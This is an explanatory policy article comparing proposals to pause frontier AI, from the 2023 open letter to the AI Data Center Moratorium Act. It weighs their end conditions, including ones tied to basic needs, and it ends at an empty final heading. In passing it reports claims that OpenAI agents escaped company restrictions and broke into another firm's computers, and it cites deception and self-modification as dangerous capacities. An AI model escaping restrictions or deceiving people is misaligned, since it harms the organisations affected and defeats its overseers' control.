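# Pausing Frontier AI Until Basic Needs Are Met: The Proposals and the Arguments

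## What it means to pause AI until a condition is met

A conditional pause on artificial intelligence is a policy that stops work on the most capable AI systems until a stated condition is met. Many proposals set a condition about safety. Others set one about people's livelihoods, and the simplest version is a demand for no more frontier AI until everyone is fed, housed and secure. "Everyone" could mean the residents of one country or the whole world, and "secure" could mean a monthly payment or a life free of money worries. The demand also leaves out who would stop the work. In March 2026, two members of Congress announced a somewhat similar bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt AI data centers until safeguards ensure, among other things, that workers share in AI's economic gains (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium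 Act*, 2026).

The question became practical in 2026, when AI systems were improving fast and in ways that frightened people. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, described how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got onto the internet despite the company's restrictions and broken into another company's computers. Fear for jobs grew too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the bank Morgan Stanley put net job losses from AI in Britain at 8% over twelve months, presumably at the companies it looked at and not across the whole workforce. By September Congress had another pause bill to consider, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, though Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. After the November midterm elections Krueger (2026), writing as an advocate,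 argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that the result showed voters wanted a pause on AI itself.

### Frontier AI, compute, training and deployment

The World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, uses "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) to mean models at the leading edge of capability, together with the agents and robots that run on them. It sets no fixed threshold, and the boundary moves as the technology advances. This is sensible for a survey, but a law that forbids "frontier" work has to define the boundary so that companies can know whether their work is covered.

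A pause is usually defined by a limit on compute, meaning the chips and processing time that go into training and running a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who propose a worldwide "pause button" for AI in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Regulatory proposals often mention figures such as 10²⁵ FLOP for one training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues favor compute because officials can measure it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But compute is only a proxy, and a fixed limit becomes outdated as better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below what developers commonly use today would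 not really pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

Training is the process that makes a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer first feeds the model enormous amounts of data, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and then refines the result in further rounds that need less compute. Deployment means putting the finished system to use, inside the company or with customers. Producing each answer, which is called inference, also uses compute. Since early 2025, developers have drawn more and more of their gains from the refining rounds and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so the line between making a model and using one has become less sharp.

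A pause can apply to training new models or to deploying existing ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the option of restraining AI, considers a regime that forbids training above a compute threshold and restricts research into more capable general-purpose systems. People could keep running existing systems, on the reasoning that these are not catastrophically dangerous. This matters for anyone worried about livelihoods, because a pause on training alone would still let employers replace workers with models already on the market.

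### Social provision

Social provision covers the public arrangements that secure basic needs, including cash benefits, public services such as health care or housing, and job guarantees. Much of the argument about AI concerns one form, universal basic income (UBI). The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a charity that promotes UBI, defines it as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. A targeted benefit, by contrast, goes only to people who qualify, for instance because they have lost a job or earn below a certain amount.

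The case for paying everyone relies on uncertainty about who will lose out, since a targeted scheme has to identify those people first. BIEN's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) notes that Anthropic, a leading AI company, admits it is hard to predict an economy in which human labor is no longer competitive, and concludes that governments should build the income floor now. However, Mureithi, who is sympathetic to the idea, concedes in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026) that a substantial universal payment in the United States would take enormous public spending.

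Most of the evidence people cite for UBI comes from programs that pay only some people. The Stanford Basic Income Lab lists 163 American pilot programs, according to Fortune, which noted that recipients usually had low incomes. In the OpenResearch study that Mureithi discusses, about 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. They put more than half of their extra spending into essentials such as food, housing and transport, but the study found no significant improvement in physical health. So "a basic income exists" and "basic needs are met" are different conditions, and a pause could depend on either.

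*The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which has more than 1,000 signers, calls for a permanent income floor paid as a dividend from AI's gains. A person can sign it and still want AI development to continue at full speed. Making AI wait until the floor exists is a separate demand that needs its own defense.

### Pauses, bans and slowdowns

People who argue about an AI pause often mean different things by "pause". *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all considered AI dangerous but could not agree on what the word meant. One of them, David Manheim, thought afterward that many opponents were against something other than what supporters wanted.

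A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, whatever has happened in the meantime. One example is the 2023 open letter's request that AI labs stop for at least six months. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a much longer pause. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarizes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The great advantage of a fixed date is that everyone can tell when it arrives. Finke objects that the date has no connection to whether the danger has passed, and that developers who expect the pause to lapse can spend it preparing to advance quickly once it ends.

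A conditional pause ends when a stated condition is met, which may happen early, late or never. One position in the 2023 debate was a "regulatory pause", which would last until governments had set up an agency able to vet new models. A permanent ban has no end condition. Sanders asked for both an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Even a "permanent" ban made by treaty could end, because, as Finke points out, international law allows the parties to any treaty to end it if they all consent. A pause also becomes a permanent ban in effect if its condition is never met.

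Other proposals call for a slowdown, which in 2026 was usually called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses the term to mean moderating *when* AI above a given capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction. The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses.

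Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a pause is a blunder because it halts progress only to resume it later from a worse position. Leicht instead prefers pacing, which has three varieties: input limits (less compute for AI development), speed limits (only so much progress at a time) and safety gates (standards that a developer must meet before going further). Safety gates overlap with conditional pauses, because a developer that falls short of the standards is paused until it meets them.

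*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes red-lighting, which means halting further progress, from green-lighting, which means approving the next step once it is safe enough to take. Carlsmith expects international green-lighting to be harder to design, partly because countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge each other's systems. A conditional pause needs a rule for green-lighting from the start, while a fixed-length pause can rely on red-lighting and an end date.

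### The parts of a conditional pause

Any proposal for a conditional pause has to specify what must stop, who will stop it, what condition ends the pause, who certifies that the condition has been met, and what happens to violators.

A pause could stop large training runs, research, the construction of data centers or the release of new models, and each would have different effects. Halting construction would slow the growth of compute, but companies could still train new models on existing chips. If only releases were halted, companies could still train models in private and use them internally.

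A company may pause its own development. Meta has promised in its safety framework to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats this as a clear commitment but calls for more detail on how the company would stop. A government can also order all the companies on its territory to stop, and a treaty can bind several governments, as in Plan A.

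Meta's critical risk level is a start trigger, an event that sets off a pause promised in advance. Bengio and colleagues call such promises "if-then commitments". An end condition specifies when work may resume, and a company can define one of the two precisely while leaving the other vague.

Finke, who writes about limits on training compute, distinguishes conditions that loosen the limit by a step from conditions that end the agreement permanently. A pause tied to basic needs could also loosen in steps. For example, a legislature could permit somewhat larger training runs each time the poverty rate falls, instead of waiting for it to reach zero. Pauses can also differ in what happens if the people in charge fail to agree. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties then cannot accept those conditions, they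 may extend the limits for two years or end them. Since an extension requires agreement, deadlock presumably favors ending them. Under a law that pauses AI "until Congress acts," deadlock would instead keep the pause in place.

Certifying that a condition has been met is hard because the judge will be under pressure. Finke expects AI developers to try to satisfy the letter of a condition regardless of its intent, and expects others to try to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. An expert council could be the judge, but governments may weigh the risks differently (mass unemployment against rogue AI, for example) and resent being bound by its decision. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave the safety rules to a new federal department. For basic needs, the judge could be a statistical agency, a court or the legislature itself.

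Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcing a pause to collecting income tax. The tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold the money before paying wages, the authorities collect arrears later, and auditors check the books. A pause needs a counterpart to each of these, and the others are much less effective when one is missing, because people can cheat undetected without audits and auditors need a clear rule to check against. Penalties vary widely across the proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, while Finke assumes that a great power that breaks a treaty will lose little besides its reputation.

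### Four tests of coherence

A pause can have all of these parts and still be incoherent. The four tests below, which are this reference's own, check only for coherence, so a pause could pass all of them and still do more harm than good.

1. *Someone can tell when the condition has come true.* A parent who rules out television until the bedroom is tidy had better settle beforehand whether clothes under the bed count.
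2. *Pausing helps to bring the condition about, or at least does not prevent it.* A café owner who closes until she has saved enough for a new oven is in trouble if the café was her only income.
3. *Meeting the condition removes the reason for pausing.* A town shuts its swimming pool because of bacteria in the water and promises to reopen once it has hired another lifeguard. The lifeguard starts on Monday, and the bacteria are still there.
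4. *The pause can last until then.* Strikers with eight weeks of strike pay can outwait an employer who will settle in six, but not one who can hold out until next year.

Finke judges end conditions by similar criteria. Verifiability corresponds to the tidy bedroom example, and accuracy, meaning whether a condition tracks the risk that prompted the limits, corresponds to the pool. Finke also wants conditions to respect national sovereignty and to have worked in earlier treaties. Both affect how long a pause can last, since a government that feels trapped is more likely to break its word. None of the criteria matches the café example. That is understandable when the aim is safety, because researchers can use the pause to study the danger. When the condition is food and housing, a proposal needs a separate argument for how stopping AI would help meet it.

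Finke also finds that verifiability and accuracy generally trade off. A fixed date scores high on verifiability and low on accuracy, while progress in preparing for advanced AI scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. A condition based on basic needs faces the same tradeoff. An official could confirm from payment records that every adult receives $1,000 a month, but those records would not show whether everyone is secure, which is much closer to what the slogan means.

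## Pauses that end when AI is judged safe or the public agrees

The best-known proposals to pause AI would end the pause when there is evidence that the technology is safe, when the public consents, or when a regulator starts work, rather than when basic needs are met. They are still useful to anyone who wants to tie a pause to basic needs, because their drafters faced the same tradeoff between how easily a condition can be verified and how accurately it reflects the pause's goal.

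### Six months to write safety rules

The idea of an AI pause reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing it if the labs did not agree quickly. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue.

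The signatories argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They thought unelected tech leaders should not decide alone whether to take that risk. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, fund safety research and build institutions to cope with the economic disruption. The signatories also asked whether to "automate away all the jobs", but the length of the pause did not depend on the answer.

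The letter had two different end conditions. It stated as a principle that labs should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, which could take decades. But it requested a pause of six months or more, and didn't say what should happen if the protocols were still unfinished after six months.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also reassured readers worried about foreign rivals that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. These answers are in tension, since a pause long enough to finish the work might also be long enough for rivals to catch up. The institute's defense was that the work did not have to be finished during the pause. Companies locked in a race would get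 a chance to talk to each other about proceeding more safely, and the letter would build political will for the rest of the work.

Like any fixed date, the letter's end date passes test 1 (someone can tell when the condition is met) but fails test 3 (meeting the condition removes the reason for pausing). The arrival of September 22, 2023, would not have made GPT-4's successor any safer unless the protocols were ready by then.

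No general pause followed. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) counted more than 30,000 signatures and reported that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings. It is hard to say how much of this happened because of the letter. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The letter did remain useful to politicians. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center bill in March 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

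### Scientific consensus and public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed another halt, this time without a fixed end date. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of October 22, and the total later passed 134,000.

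The prohibition would stop much less AI development than the pause proposed in 2023. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Work on less capable AI could continue, including tools for medicine, energy and education, which many of the signatories say they want. But the prohibition depends on what a system can do, which a developer may not know until it has trained the system. A compute limit avoids this problem.

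The signatories disagree about what kind of measure they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasts it with the temporary pause of 2023 and describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's reading fits the wording better because the prohibition has end conditions, but if the world never meets them, the measure will be a ban in practice.

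Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, makes the clearest argument for the scientific condition. He told the institute that researchers must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through the systems' own flaws or through misuse. The condition does well on test 3, because if experts broadly agreed that they could build superintelligence safely, and they were right, the main reason for the prohibition would be gone.

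The statement is weak on Test 1 because it does not specify which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, or who would declare that one had been reached. The experts would also be forecasting how safe a machine would be before anyone had built it, and they couldn't build one to check. Climate science has an international panel whose job is to report what researchers agree on. AI's closest equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveys the evidence but does not rule on whether anyone may proceed. A government that adopted the statement would need to create a body to make that ruling, and the companies and the campaigners would both care very much who sat on it.

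Public buy-in is hard to establish even though pollsters can measure opinion, as the institute's own poll shows. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in the poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% is everyone who did not back the status quo, presumably including people who had no opinion. If lifting a prohibition legally required the public's consent, both sides would commission polls worded to suit them. A referendum or a vote in the legislature would give a clearer answer, but it would not settle which countries' publics had to agree to lift a prohibition meant to cover the world.

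Under the statement, enough public opposition would keep the prohibition in force even if experts agreed that superintelligence was safe. Workers could have good reason to object, because a perfectly controllable machine could still put most people out of work. Hardin's list of the dangers of superintelligence begins with "economic displacement and disempowerment", and human extinction comes later. The consent requirement is the only part of the safety proposals that could make the end of a pause depend on livelihoods. Voters might refuse to agree until they knew how they would pay the rent. They might also agree for some other reason, or change their minds after an election, so requiring their consent does not guarantee that anyone's needs are met.

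The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that combines the two ideas and appoints a judge to decide when the pause can end. The treaty would halt training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people "know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". A general-purpose model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers expect it to be more capable. The treaty would exempt narrow systems, such as one that checks scans for signs of cancer.

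An international AI safety agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear programs, would judge safety. It would have to approve the release of finished models and any new training run above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. The agency would therefore also oversee many models far too small to fall under the ban on training. It could approve one run and refuse the next, so nobody would have to declare on a single day that AI as a whole has become safe.

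That makes the condition more workable, but the standard remains severe. PauseAI would allow training above the GPT-4 line only if its safety "can be guaranteed", which is true of few technologies, and it warns against relying entirely on tests of finished models. PauseAI accepts that if the problem of making such systems safe turns out to have no solution, nobody should ever train them. This will alarm critics who fear an endless pause, but it is consistent, because under test 3 a pause justified by a danger that never goes away must never end.

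Democratic control is the vaguer half of PauseAI's condition. The group thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control, so a privately controlled system would not meet the condition even if it were proven safe. PauseAI does not describe what would meet it. Giving every country a seat on the agency's board might be enough, or holding a vote in each parliament. If the agency had to decide this itself, it would be making a political choice, even if the choice were described as a technical one.

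PauseAI also expects its pause to get harder to maintain. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of training a dangerous model could fall to a few thousand dollars, and inspectors could not monitor everyone able to afford that. The group therefore suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and perhaps slowing progress in chips. A pause with a condition that might take decades to meet would need such restrictions, which would affect far more than a handful of AI companies. The GPT-4 limit is also much more demanding than it was in 2023, because GPT-4 was the best model available then and is now far below the models people use every day.

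### A federal agency with working rules

Ending the pause depends less on scientists under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the bill's summary, the pause on advanced AI lasts until a new federal agency is "up and running" and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would begin at once, apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its rules in place.

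From then on, companies would need the department's permission. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, Stan reports. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it publicly. A board of outside experts would advise the department.

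The sponsors' argument is about who is in charge of AI. Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' Senate office, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison helps explain the end condition, since a city regulates food trucks through rules, inspections and the power to shut them down, without requiring proof that none will ever poison anyone.

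The Act does much better on test 1 than PauseAI's treaty or the 2025 statement, because a court can check whether a department exists and has published its rules. But "fully staffed" could mean either that the department's leaders are in office or that every position is filled, which may never happen in a large agency. The sponsors' summary also leaves out who would formally declare the department ready.

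Test 3 is harder for the bill to meet, because a new department can have offices, lawyers and detailed rules and still be unable to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Much would depend on the president, since the department would be part of the cabinet. Roll Call reports that Donald Trump, speaking at the United Nations the day before the bill came out, described AI as a race that America must win. A president with that view could appoint people who wrote weak rules quickly, and the pause would end while the danger remained. A president who disliked the whole idea of the department might leave it unstaffed, which on Stan's account of the bill would prolong the pause against that president's wishes.

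Creating the department would not by itself make AI safe, but a competent and honest department could block a system until it was safe. The Act's end condition therefore leaves the real decision to the department, which makes it again for each new system.

The Act's ban on superintelligence would outlast the pause, so the Act does not rely on the department alone. This breaks with earlier proposals. Under the 2025 statement, superintelligence becomes permissible once scientists and the public are satisfied, whereas under the Act it stays illegal even then, unless Congress changes the law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Some of the bill's supporters sound closer to the 2025 statement's position. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who said that a ban would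 be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Ending the pause would also allow less than it appears to if the permanent ban covered most of what companies wanted to build next. Hardin's definition of superintelligence requires a system to beat *all* humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Under the sponsors' summary, a system need only "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model as good as an ordinary professional at law, programming and accounting might qualify. Axios notes that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that the company's president said might already amount to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. Roll Call reports that the ban also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to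 modify their own functions. Depending on how broadly these definitions were read, the department would have very little to approve, or companies could go a long way before the ban applied.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

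### Promises to stop if something goes wrong

AI companies' own safety frameworks let work continue by default and stop it only if a trigger for starting a pause is met. The proposals above would instead stop work now and let it resume when their condition is met.

In a typical framework, the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, such as serious help with building a biological weapon, and tests its models as it develops them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add the safeguards it promised for that level, and if it can't, it must stop. Most such promises therefore also have an end condition, often unstated, that work can resume once the safeguards are in place.

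In August 2026, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale them up outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta promised to stop development at a critical level of risk, and OpenAI promised to halt further development at a "critical" threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Anthropic's "and/or" would have let it keep training a model and delay only its release, while the promises from Meta and OpenAI covered development itself.

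In a letter, Sanders told the three companies that the moment to stop had come. As evidence, he wrote that models from all three had escaped their control, that scientists had used AI to create new viruses, and that the head of the CIA had compared AI models to nuclear weapons. The companies did not stop. A few weeks later, his office charged that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words".

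That charge comes from an opponent, and the evidence behind it is weaker than it sounds. "Critical" in these promises is a level on the company's own scale. An AI system breaking into another company's computers, though alarming, does not by itself show that the system has reached the level at which its developer promised to stop. The dispute does show that the promises fail test 1, because a senator could say that the threshold had been crossed, the company could carry on as though it had not, and no outsider had the authority to decide. Casar objected that companies set voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk, which is "not how this works in any other industry".

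A company can also rewrite its framework, so a promise Anthropic made in 2023 may no longer have been in force in 2026. (Anthropic and OpenAI later made separate offers to slow down.) The frameworks do better on test 3, because a well-chosen trigger identifies a particular danger and safeguards that work remove it. But this applies only to dangers the company thought to list, and none of the promises Sanders quoted mentions jobs.

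### The conditions compared

| Proposal | What stops | What lets work resume | Who judges | Easy to check? | Removes the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Anyone with a calendar | Yes | Only if safety rules are ready |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | No | Largely, if the experts are right |
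| PauseAI's treaty | Training beyond GPT-4 | Known safety and democratic control | An international agency | No, but there is a judge | Yes, if the agency is right |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI for now, superintelligence permanently | A department with staff and rules | Unclear | Mostly | Only if the department does its job |
| Company frameworks | The company's own development or releases | Safeguards catch up | The company | Not for outsiders | For the dangers it lists |

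These proposals differ most in practice when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be. Suppose half the experts think the next model is safe and half do not. Under PauseAI's treaty or the 2025 statement, nobody may build it, so if it would have been harmless, the world loses whatever good it could have done. Under a company framework, work continues unless the company decides that its own model has crossed the line, so if the company misses a real danger, everyone is exposed to it. The 2023 letter would have let work resume after a set period, whether or not the experts agreed. The Act would leave the decision to officials, who would first have to be appointed.

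Two people could agree completely on how well a safety test works and still disagree about whether a pause should end. If one thinks a mistake could kill millions, they will accept many needless delays to prevent one and will want developers to bear the burden of proof. If the other thinks such disasters are very unlikely, they will find that much delay absurd.

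## Pauses that end when workers and the public are provided for

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act is the closest American lawmakers have come to a pause that lasts until people have what they need. Sanders introduced it in the Senate in March 2026 as S. 4214, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House in June as H.R. 9442. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI product safety, who gets the economic gains, and the harm data centers do to the places around them.

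The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders described the aim as slowing AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Job loss is a major concern for the sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with the statements and plans of ten prominent people, and six entries concern machines replacing workers. In one, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

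### What Congress would have to pass

Section 3(b) sets the conditions for ending the pause. Subparagraph (A) requires the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. The review must ensure that products are "safe and effective", a phrase familiar from American drug law, and that they do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity. The bill does not define an AI product, so the term could cover only the most capable chatbots or every phone app that contains a trained model. The reference to working families is just as broad. A regulator might use it to block a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or accounting software that works as intended but puts a million bookkeepers out of work.

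Subparagraph (B) is the closest to a basic-needs condition. Under it, Congress must ensure that the gains from AI and robotics "will benefit workers, not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies". The laws must include policies that prevent AI from displacing workers and that share the companies' wealth with the people of the United States. Congress would have to address both goals, because a basic income would share the wealth but leave employers free to replace their staff, while a ban on AI layoffs would do nothing for people who were already out of work.

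The bill doesn't specify how much wealth must be shared or how, so a check for $20 a year would technically qualify. In June, Sanders proposed a far more ambitious plan in a separate Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would require every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue enough new stock to give the Treasury half of the company. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments and on securing "a decent and dignified standard of living" for everyone in the country, including health care and housing.

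*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the fund at $7 trillion. If Congress spent 5 percent of that, or $350 billion, on equal checks, each of roughly 340 million Americans would get a little over $1,000 a year, while participants in the OpenResearch study got $1,000 a month. The checks could also vary a lot from year to year. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders' bill cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. So many people would still struggle to pay the rent even if the public owned half the AI industry. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Moratorium Act does not require a plan anywhere near this large.

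Subparagraph (C) sets rules for data centers that companies build or upgrade after the moratorium. They must not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They cannot receive government subsidies, they must create union jobs, and affected communities must have the power to reject them. A judge who read "harm the environment" literally might find that no data center qualifies.

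Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes Senator Raphael Warnock's narrower plan for Georgia. Warnock would lift a statewide moratorium only for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and don't involve secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. A developer whose project met these conditions could start building while others waited. Under the Moratorium Act, the same developer would have to wait until Congress had also dealt with layoffs and product approval.

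Under paragraph (2), construction could restart only if these laws also included a provision expressly ending the moratorium. This makes test 1 (someone can tell when the condition has come true) much easier to meet, because anyone can look up whether a law contains the provision, while economists could argue for years about whether workers are benefiting from AI. But it also leaves the judgment of Congress's work to Congress, which could end the moratorium on the day a wealth-sharing law took effect, before anyone had received a payment.

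A later Congress could also end the moratorium without seriously meeting the conditions. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a new majority could pass a weak law that it called worker protection and use it to end the moratorium, or simply repeal the Act. The list in section 3(b) would then only give critics something to cite. But the president could veto either bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who supported the moratorium could keep it in place with the help of 34 senators.

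Section 3(b) is the same in the House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), as posted by Ocasio-Cortez. Only the publicity differs. Sanders' press release warned of products that threaten "the future of humanity", while the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a threat to "long-term economic and social stability". The House bill itself still refers to the future of humanity.

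The shorter descriptions of the bill leave out more of its requirements. According to its official title, the moratorium lasts until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The summary in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) refers to "comprehensive AI legislation". Someone who read only these might expect a strong safety law to end the moratorium, but the requirements on workers and local harm would still be unmet.

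### The cost of "and"

The word "and" joins the three subparagraphs, so Congress must satisfy all of them. There is a good argument for requiring all three, since product approval doesn't help a translator who has been laid off, and a monthly check doesn't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. If meeting the condition is supposed to remove the reason for pausing (test 3), a pause with several reasons needs a condition for each. Requiring all three may also hold a coalition together, since a union and an environmental group would each have to keep supporting the moratorium until the other was satisfied.

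The drawback of requiring several conditions is a longer pause. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three conditions has a 10% chance of being met in any year, that the chances are independent, and that a condition stays met once it has been met. Meeting one condition would take 10 years on average, and meeting all three would take about 18.

To get that figure, start by adding the three separate waits, which gives 30 years. This counts the overlapping time more than once, so subtract the average wait for the first condition in each pair. The chance that at least one of two conditions is met in a given year is 19%, so that wait is 1/0.19, or about 5.3 years, and there are three pairs. That subtracts too much, so add back the wait for the first of all three, which is 1/0.271, or about 3.7 years:

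30 − 15.8 + 3.7 ≈ 17.9 years

The pause would last 3.7 years on average if meeting any one of the three were enough. Requiring all three makes it almost five times as long.

Adding more conditions lengthens the pause less than including a single very unlikely one. Splitting section 3(b)(1) into eight separate demands (product approval, job protection, wealth sharing and five local rules) gives an average of about 26 years on the same assumptions. If Congress had a 1% chance each year of passing a wealth-sharing law, that law alone would take 100 years on average.

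In practice, the chances of meeting the conditions would be linked. One election could give a party the votes to meet them all, and the Act lets Congress do so in a single law, so the wait might be little longer than for the hardest condition alone. But meeting one condition could make another harder to meet. Voters who supported the moratorium because of their electricity bills may lose interest in sharing AI's wealth once the bills stop rising.

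### The bill's prospects

Congress has done little with the bill. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House and Senate versions as the same. By the end of August, the House version had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and neither of the two committees that received it had acted.

The bill's chances improved when Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. On November 17, current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol to urge Congress to pass it, as the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had called for a data center moratorium the week before. But both versions of the bill expire with the current Congress in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto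 any version that passes.

It is also unclear how many of the moratorium's new supporters care about its conditions for workers. At the November event, Representative Chellie Pingree complained about energy prices, the strained grid and pollution. Hawley's main bill on data centers would make them supply their own power. Matt Hasan, an economist who thinks a national moratorium would be blunt and costly, told Newsweek that demanding accountability and being prepared to halt construction nationally are "not the same". People who would halt construction because of electricity bills may not want the halt to last until AI companies share their wealth.

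### The September bill has no such condition

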